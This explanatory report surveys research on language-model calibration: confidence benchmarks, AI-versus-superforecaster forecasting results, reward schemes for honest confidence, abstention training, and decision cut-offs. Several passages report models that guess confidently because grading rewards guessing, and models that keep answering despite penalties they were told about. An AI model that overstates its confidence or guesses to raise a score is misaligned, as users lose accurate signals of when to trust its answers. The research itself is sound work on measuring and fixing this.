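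The "unknowable" questions are also flawed. Models usually gave their answers a 25% chance of being right, but the better models were right considerably more often. Kiosks aren't equally likely to be any of four colours, and the question writer's wrong options may contain clues. The models' underconfidence here is a real error, but it is weak evidence of how they handle questions with no clues. It is also an exception to the hard-easy effect, because the models lowered their confidence too much on questions that looked impossible.

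Many refusals had nothing to do with uncertainty. Most came on the word-lookup questions, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, and each refusal counted as an honest guess.

ConfidenceBench tests only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it leaves out open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's. None of its fifteen models came out after July 2026, so its scores may not apply to the companies' latest models.

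### A study of 24,000 answers

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four public tests. They report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.122 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.185 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.272 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.726 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Kimi K2 stated 95.7% confidence but was right only 23.3% of the time. Ghosh and Panday compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate themselves.

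Some of the data behind these figures looks faulty. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where random guessing would get 25%. The most likely cause is software that misread the model's answers. If so, the ECE of 0.726 reflects the software's errors as much as the model's calibration.

Two of the published standard deviations are also impossible. Numbers between 0 and 100 that average 86.0 can't have a standard deviation above about 35, but the paper gives 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 99.5, the limit is about 7 and the paper gives 16.1. Ghosh and Panday treat the 41.0 as evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. Their other results are evidence against this, because the model stated higher confidence on trivia (88%), where it got 46% right, than on sentence completion (74%), where it got 83%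 right.

Even with clean data, the comparison with the Dunning-Kruger effect would be weak. If every model's stated confidence is always about 97%, the least accurate model automatically has the highest ECE, even if weaker models are no worse at recognizing their errors. The finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gives confidence near 100% is more credible, because Michael and colleagues found the same on true-or-false trivia, where its stated confidence was 99.4% and its accuracy was 84.9%.

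### Forecasts of events that haven't happened

Forecasting tests rule out memorised answers by using questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether Andy Burnham will still be prime minister next summer. Researchers score the model's probabilities once the outcomes are known. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that several papers claiming that language models beat top human forecasters relied on questions that had already resolved. A model can pick up the outcomes of such questions from its training data or a web search.

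#### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that language models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

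By July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best came from the startup Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. In tests for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters, Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, and the other systems had values from 0.14 to 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

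The human forecasts all date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment to put them on the same scale as new ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

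Another complication is that many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the forecasters see the going price. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens is itself a forecast of about 36%. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, asked how much the forecasters add to it. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% gets 50:

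| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were given, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each looks better than the price if tested alone. Access to the price gave Cassi's system no advantage over the superforecasters, who had seen it too, but a respectable score on market questions may come more from the price than from the model. Without the price, the baseline models were barely better than a coin toss.

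Scores from different months aren't comparable either, because the scale depends on the whole pool of questions. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed.

#### Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems could overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its tournaments compare a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus picked the ten best bots using one set of questions and compared the teams on 99 others, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on those 99. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

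Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
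| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be noise, but the change between spring and summer could easily be chance. Individual professionals still had an edge, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four of the ten in summer. Pooling more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

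To compare the underlying models, Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own in spring, nearly all with the same prompt. GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points relative to the others, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and o3 with 8.5. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. None of these simple bots reached the top ten of the full tournament, whose winner combined several news and search services with repeated forecasts.

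Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so an ordinary chatbot's forecasts will probably be less accurate than the headline results suggest.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

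The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. The Cup also rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a program that can update its forecasts constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results. The professional tournaments are better evidence of forecasting skill, and they suggest that AI and human forecasters are nearly equal.

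None of these rankings measures calibration separately from discrimination. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

It is also unclear how far these results extend to conditional questions, such as how a successful new trial would change the chance that regulators approve semaglutide for alcohol use disorder. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems had probably improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters.

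## Training models to state the confidence they have

Much of the overconfidence in current models comes from post-training. Developers can also use post-training to reduce it, by rewarding a model for stating its confidence honestly or by teaching it when to say "I don't know".

### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints them. The charts compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. This training has the model try many answers, scores each one and makes the high-scoring answers more likely. GPT-4 was well calibrated before it and clearly less so afterwards.

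Post-training also worsens calibration in newer models. Across six open models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Presenting the questions in chat format, as most users do, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

Next-token training explains why base models are calibrated about wording, but not why they are calibrated about meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, offers an explanation. It samples 50 answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and treats the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

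Suppose that on certain questions the largest group of answers has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training penalty simply by moving probability from that group to the other answers until the group's share is 60%. Under the logarithmic penalty used in training, this would reduce the penalty by about 0.02 per question. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no change of this type would lower the penalty. They assume, plausibly, that training finds the changes that are easy to learn. If so, a well-trained base model shouldn't have any easy reductions left.

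This change is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide between meanings. It doesn't have to identify the right answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for short factual answers, but not for problems the model has to reason through before answering.

More than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly support this. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When they reasoned through maths problems before answering, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the sampled answers.

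Reinforcement learning breaks the mechanism because it optimizes for a different goal. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but a model that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the first answer's share towards 100%, although that answer still has only a 60% chance of being right. This also makes repeated sampling less informative, since the answers agree more often than they should.

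Some kinds of post-training damage calibration more than others. The Apple study compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one trained only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the one further trained on people's or graders' preferences between pairs of answers did not. However, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that imitation training also generally weakened calibration, especially when training was longer or the data set was full of similar instructions. These results are probably compatible, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and a small, repetitive data set doesn't resemble much of what users ask.

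### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set out to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, starting with base models. A model can't infer a person's birthday from any pattern, so it has to have seen it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that fits its training text well will therefore make errors of this kind.

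An assistant could avoid wrong answers by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants rarely do so because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

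Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Suppose a model is 60% sure that the first trial of a GLP-1 drug for alcohol use disorder tested exenatide. On an ordinary test, it should answer. With the penalty, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

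Some school exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold, because otherwise cautious and bold models will apply different ones. They also want the penalties added to the main tests that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test does little good if a model that admits uncertainty still scores lower on all the others.

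#### Objections and replies

The survey of tests shows what they reward, but not that they caused the guessing. A published test score isn't the same as a training reward. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give some experimental support for the causal link in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* In their earlier experiments, they trained three models with either a right-or-wrong reward or one that penalised mistakes. Under a score that penalised mistakes, training with the penalty did better in all six combinations of model and question set. So right-or-wrong rewards do encourage guessing, at least in small experiments. These experiments don't show how closely companies' own training rewards resemble the public tests.

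A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't give a model an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. A model that wrongly puts that chance at 90% will keep answering and losing points. A confidence threshold only sorts answers into those above it and those below it, so a reader can't distinguish a claim at 76% from one at 99%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right, wrong or don't know" is a crude scheme, but defend it as a practical improvement on right-or-wrong grading.

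Kalai and colleagues argue that even with web search, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, however good the model, because some questions have no available answer. It also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

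A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. It keeps both halves of the argument, but the new title emphasizes the tests.

#### What developers ask for in writing

Developers' written rules for their models don't favour guessing. Early versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives the last three the same score. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and transparent about their own confidence.

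Training requires more than a ranking, because the software needs a number for each outcome.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The simplest way to teach a model to state its confidence is by example. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this with GPT-3 in 2022, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) recounts. They measured how often the model was right and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. Cacioli's experiment, described earlier, was a variation on this.

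Such targets describe the model as it was before training, and can become outdated as it changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this, because it scores the confidence that the model states at each stage. Damani and colleagues, a team at MIT, use this reward:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The model gets a point for being right and loses the squared error of its confidence, as in the Brier score:

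| | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.36 |

If no answer earned 0, these rewards would put the outcomes in the same order as the Model Spec.

It might seem that a model could do well by choosing answers whose confidence is easy to get right, even if the answers themselves are bad. For an answer that is right with probability p, however, the expected reward is:

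p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then p², so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With confidence stated honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the squared error (the Brier score), the 60% answer would have an expected reward of −0.24, and the model could do better by writing something absurd and giving it 0% confidence, which earns 0. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score would also make the 60% answer earn less than the absurd one, because its expected reward would be 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. The combination works with the Brier score because its penalty can never exceed 1, the reward for a right answer.

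#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, common sense, science and maths.

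| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a second model that judges the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE on familiar questions was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, and the AUROC was 0.50. We would expect both results if the model claimed to be certain of everything. Adding the Brier term removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point.

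Calibration improved more than discrimination. AUROC reached 0.69, and the Brier score on familiar questions was 0.21. Always stating the model's overall accuracy of 62.1% would have given a Brier score of 0.235, so the individual confidences carry some information, but not much.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the conventionally trained model to write an analysis of its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

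On unfamiliar questions, an ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still high. When the model gave several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right. A model trained this way on trivia can't be relied on to be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence about drug trials.

### When a model never tries a low number

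Reinforcement learning can only score what the model writes. If a model writes "95%" every time, training can't reinforce "30%", even where "30%" would have scored higher. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that this is a practical problem in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten answers per maths question from three recent open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

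They also prove that the training signal for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states that value. Training therefore hardly changes how often the model states rare values, even when they would be much better. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, the average confidence became more accurate, but the model still used only a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on another, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

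Wang and colleagues report that AUROC didn't rise during this training, but in their final tests the average AUROC on maths was 0.824 after training, compared with 0.719 for the original model. The narrow range of values therefore seems to limit what the model can learn from the reward, without making the reward useless.

Their solution is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins:

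1. Sample 50 answers to each question and check them.
2. Give each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own outcome (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers get (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 and the wrong ones (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. The average target is still 0.6.
3. Select equal numbers of answers for each target. Otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
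4. Train the model to state the target after every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only of the right ones.

In the last step, Wang and colleagues keep the wrong answers and use them only to teach the model low confidence. This avoids the problem with Cacioli's first attempt, which failed because it lost nearly all the low-confidence targets.

They tried this preparation with five reward methods, including Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR. The familiar tests were in maths, and the unfamiliar ones were mostly trivia and reading. The table gives the average ECE without and with the preparation:

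| Method | Familiar, without | Familiar, with | Unfamiliar, without | Unfamiliar, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

ECE fell in every case, and accuracy rose slightly. Training that rewarded only correctness had left ECE at 0.315 on the familiar tests and 0.515 on the unfamiliar ones. On its own, the fine-tuning lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tests from 0.657 to 0.612, so it isn't a substitute for reinforcement learning.

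Even with the preparation, the results on unfamiliar questions were still weak. The best average Brier score was 0.217, for a model that got 44.8% of the answers right, which is better than the 0.247 it would have scored by always stating 44.8% confidence. The main experiments used a model with only 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method works on the largest models.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

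A model can learn to withhold answers that are probably wrong instead of stating a number. Such training can build on some information that models already process about whether they can answer a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly ten models favoured the first word of an answer over the first word of a phrase like "I don't know". This preference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

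Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to about 5% of each model's components. The earlier ones tended to make answering more likely, and the later ones counteracted this, often too weakly. A small program that read the activations of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did. It also withheld 2.5 times fewer answers that the model should have given.

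They conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. The program's success is good evidence that the models make poor use of information they have. But many of the test questions were unanswerable because the necessary text was missing or nobody could know the answer, and recognising such questions is different from recognising that one has forgotten a fact, such as a birthday.

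In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain on ordinary factual questions that have answers. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model to choose between giving a short answer and saying "I don't know". The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, labelled right or wrong. The selector estimated the probability that an answer was right and showed the answer only if that probability was above a threshold.

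At threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one cost t, and abstaining earned 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with every score multiplied by 1 − t, so it also makes answering worthwhile only above t. The results average thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. TriviaQA is the question set used in training, and NQ-Open is a new one:

| | TriviaQA questions answered | Answers that were wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
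|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter using the original model's P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

When told the threshold, the original model still answered most questions and lost points. The selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer mistakes. Its advantage on TriviaQA was statistically clear and appeared in all three training runs.

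The reinforcement-learning results varied too much between runs to show whether any of the tested changes helped. One possible reason is similar to the problem Wang and colleagues found. The training compares eight answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If none of the eight says "I don't know", the penalty for answering lowers all their scores equally, so the comparison doesn't push the model towards abstaining. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results, and they note that other teams have successfully trained models to abstain using different methods.

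The comparison also isn't fair, because the two approaches used different amounts of data and computation. Still, the selector looks like the better first choice for someone with one model and a modest budget, because it took less computing time per training run and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

On NQ-Open, no method beat always saying "I don't know". At the 0.65 threshold, fewer than 35% of the selector's answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. Strict grading explains part of this. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the software had marked wrong were right. Correcting the reviewed labels brought the selector's overall NQ-Open score closer to zero, but not above it.

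The selector was still better than P(True) at telling right NQ-Open answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. But its probabilities came from a correction fitted on TriviaQA, and Terven and colleagues deliberately left that correction unchanged. Refitting it on labelled NQ-Open questions might recover some of the loss.

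## Turning a probability into a verdict

A fact-checking site, or a program that acts on a model's answers, often needs a "true" or "false". The simplest way to get one is to pick a cut-off and call every claim with a probability above it true. With a cut-off of 0.5, claims at 0.55 and claims at 0.99 get the same verdict, although a calibrated model is wrong 45 times as often at 0.55.

Suppose a calibrated model calls 100 claims true, giving half of them a probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.99. About 23 of the claims are false, and an editor has time to check 20. An editor who can see the probabilities will check claims at 0.55 and find about 9 errors, leaving 14. An editor who sees only the verdicts has to pick 20 claims at random and will find about 5 errors, leaving 18.

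In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) studied this problem of limited review by comparing two scores for a model's answers to maths problems: the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked if an answer was right, and the score from a probe on its activations. For one model, the two scores' AUROCs weren't clearly different. But when reviewers could check only the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. AUROC can miss such a difference because it averages performance over every possible amount of review.

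An editor choosing which claims to review needs only the order of the scores, so even a badly calibrated model can help. But setting a cut-off based on the consequences of mistakes requires accurate probabilities.

### The cut-off depends on the costs

Let *a* be the cost of acting on a false claim and *b* the cost of failing to act on a true one. If the claim has probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and not acting has an expected cost of pb. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

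p > a / (a + b)

The earlier umbrella example, with costs of 1 and 3, gives 1/4, which is its 25% threshold.

People can agree about the evidence for a claim and still need different verdicts, because their mistakes have different consequences. Suppose the probability that semaglutide reduces heavy drinking is 0.8 (the losses below are invented). For a research team choosing drugs for a new trial, including a useless drug is a loss of 1 and leaving out a useful one is a loss of 4, so the cut-off is 0.2 and the team should treat the claim as true. A patient is considering giving up an established treatment and relying on semaglutide. If the drug doesn't work, the patient may relapse, which is a loss of 9, while missing out on a drug that works is a loss of 1. The patient's cut-off is therefore 0.9, and the patient shouldn't rely on the claim.

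The patient still shouldn't call the claim false, since it is four times as likely to be true as false. A system can instead withhold its verdict, for example by passing the claim to a person, at some cost *c*. It should then say "true" when the probability is above 1 − c/a, say "false" when it is below c/b, and withhold its verdict in between. If either error costs 10 and a person's check costs 1, the system should decide alone only when the probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1. A check that costs more than 5 is never worthwhile. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

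### Twenty true claims that are probably not all true

Suppose an answer contains twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, and the cut-off for calling a claim true is 0.85. The system calls all twenty true. But the probability that all twenty are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so "At least one of these claims is false" has a probability of about 0.88. The system should call that true as well, which makes its twenty-one verdicts inconsistent.

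The philosopher David Makinson described this situation in 1965 as the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that accepting every claim above a probability cut-off can lead to a contradiction. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the claim that any particular ticket will lose has a probability of 0.999. With a cut-off of 0.99, we should accept all 1,000 of these claims, which together imply that no ticket wins, even though we know one will. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any cut-off below 1.

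These paradoxes are the main objection to the popular view that believing something is being sufficiently confident of it, an idea that Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) credit to John Locke in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*. It seems that a rational person who believes each of two things should also believe both together, and shouldn't believe a contradiction. In the lottery, someone who believes every claim for which their confidence is above a cut-off can't meet both requirements.

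The usual reply, which Kyburg himself gave, is to drop the first requirement. The risk of error accumulates as claims are combined, so someone can reasonably believe each claim without believing that all of them are true. The chance that a combination is false is at most the sum of the chances that its parts are false. If three claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all three are true is at least 0.97, however they depend on each other. For twenty claims at 0.9, the same calculation guarantees nothing. Critics object that this reply allows someone to believe every premise of a valid argument and still be right not to believe the conclusion.

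Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, goes further with two arguments that a person can rationally give a claim a probability of 1 without believing it. If he is right, no probability cut-off is high enough to define belief.

The reply works well for a fact-checking system, which doesn't have to settle what belief is. The system can keep the probabilities and avoid treating a list of "true" verdicts as a single true claim. For the twenty claims, it could add that about two are probably false. If a reader needs all twenty to be right with a probability of 0.9, and the claims are independent, each one needs a probability of about 0.995.

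### Do models act on their own confidence?

A developer could tell a model how much a wrong answer matters and let it decide whether to answer, instead of applying a cut-off to its confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. By the penalty formula described earlier, a model should answer only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10 and above 99% when it is 100.

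The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed the same. Steady confidence is good, because a claim doesn't become less likely when more depends on it. Gao's *Credal sensitivism* discusses the view that high stakes change how confident people are, but a published probability shouldn't work this way. The models should instead have raised their cut-off for answering, which they didn't do. On difficult science questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated 67.5% confidence on average, and its decisions matched its own confidence only 0.5% of the time.

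The standard prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer. But the results were almost the same when Wang and colleagues told them to abstain if they weren't confident enough.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored if software had withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below the right cut-off. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved all ten models' scores at high penalties, but all ten stayed below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering less often, and because the models were overconfident, too many wrong answers still passed the cut-off. On school maths, the cut-off slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because the model was underconfident there and the software withheld right answers.

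A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing the costs. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told twelve versions of small open models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so lacking a good estimate was not their only problem.

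Other evidence suggests that models do use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models were more likely to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, steering the activations towards high confidence made it abstain less often, and steering them towards low confidence made it abstain more often.

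The steering result is slightly less impressive because of how the researchers found the "confidence" direction. They compared cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was slight, so moving along that direction might directly change the model's willingness to abstain. The predictions from the first round don't have this problem.

These findings are compatible because a model's confidence can influence which questions it declines even if the stated penalties have little effect on how many it declines. Moon notes that the larger models in the study by Kumaran and colleagues did abstain more when told to use a higher threshold, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. For now, it is safer to apply the cut-off in software, as Terven and colleagues did with their selector.

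### A verdict with a probability of 1.000

Some systems ask a model to reason about the evidence before giving a verdict, then treat the verdict's token probability as the model's confidence. This number is rarely useful.

Xu tried it with the open model gpt-oss-120b, which had to label claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Over 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. "Conflicting" was the second most likely verdict only once. In 57 responses, the model chose "supported" or "refuted" for a claim that the reference answers labelled conflicting, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of them. *VERDI* (2026) reports similar results for judgements of summaries and factual claims, with at least 99.4% of the probabilities above 0.999.

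The model wasn't necessarily certain, because it had written its reasoning first. Once the text has argued that the evidence refutes a claim, "refuted" is the obvious next word. The token probability measures how well the verdict fits that particular piece of reasoning, but the model might have reasoned differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) takes this into account by averaging over many samples of reasoning:

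P(verdict) = Σ P(verdict | reasoning) × P(reasoning)

Suppose the reasoning supports "refuted" in seven of ten samples and "conflicting" in the other three, and each sample's final verdict has a probability of 0.9999. Any one sample looks certain, but averaging the probabilities across all ten gives "refuted" only 0.7.

Xu also ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services, with identical prompts and both set to always pick the most likely token. The verdicts differed on 62 of the 279 claims. The services may run the model slightly differently, so this isn't the same as sampling twice from one system, but the differences are hard to reconcile with near-certainty about the verdict.

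A low token probability for "conflicting" also doesn't show that a model failed to detect a conflict. Xu tested this by asking models in a new session whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The test didn't work reliably for gpt-oss-120b, so we don't know whether that model detected the conflicts.

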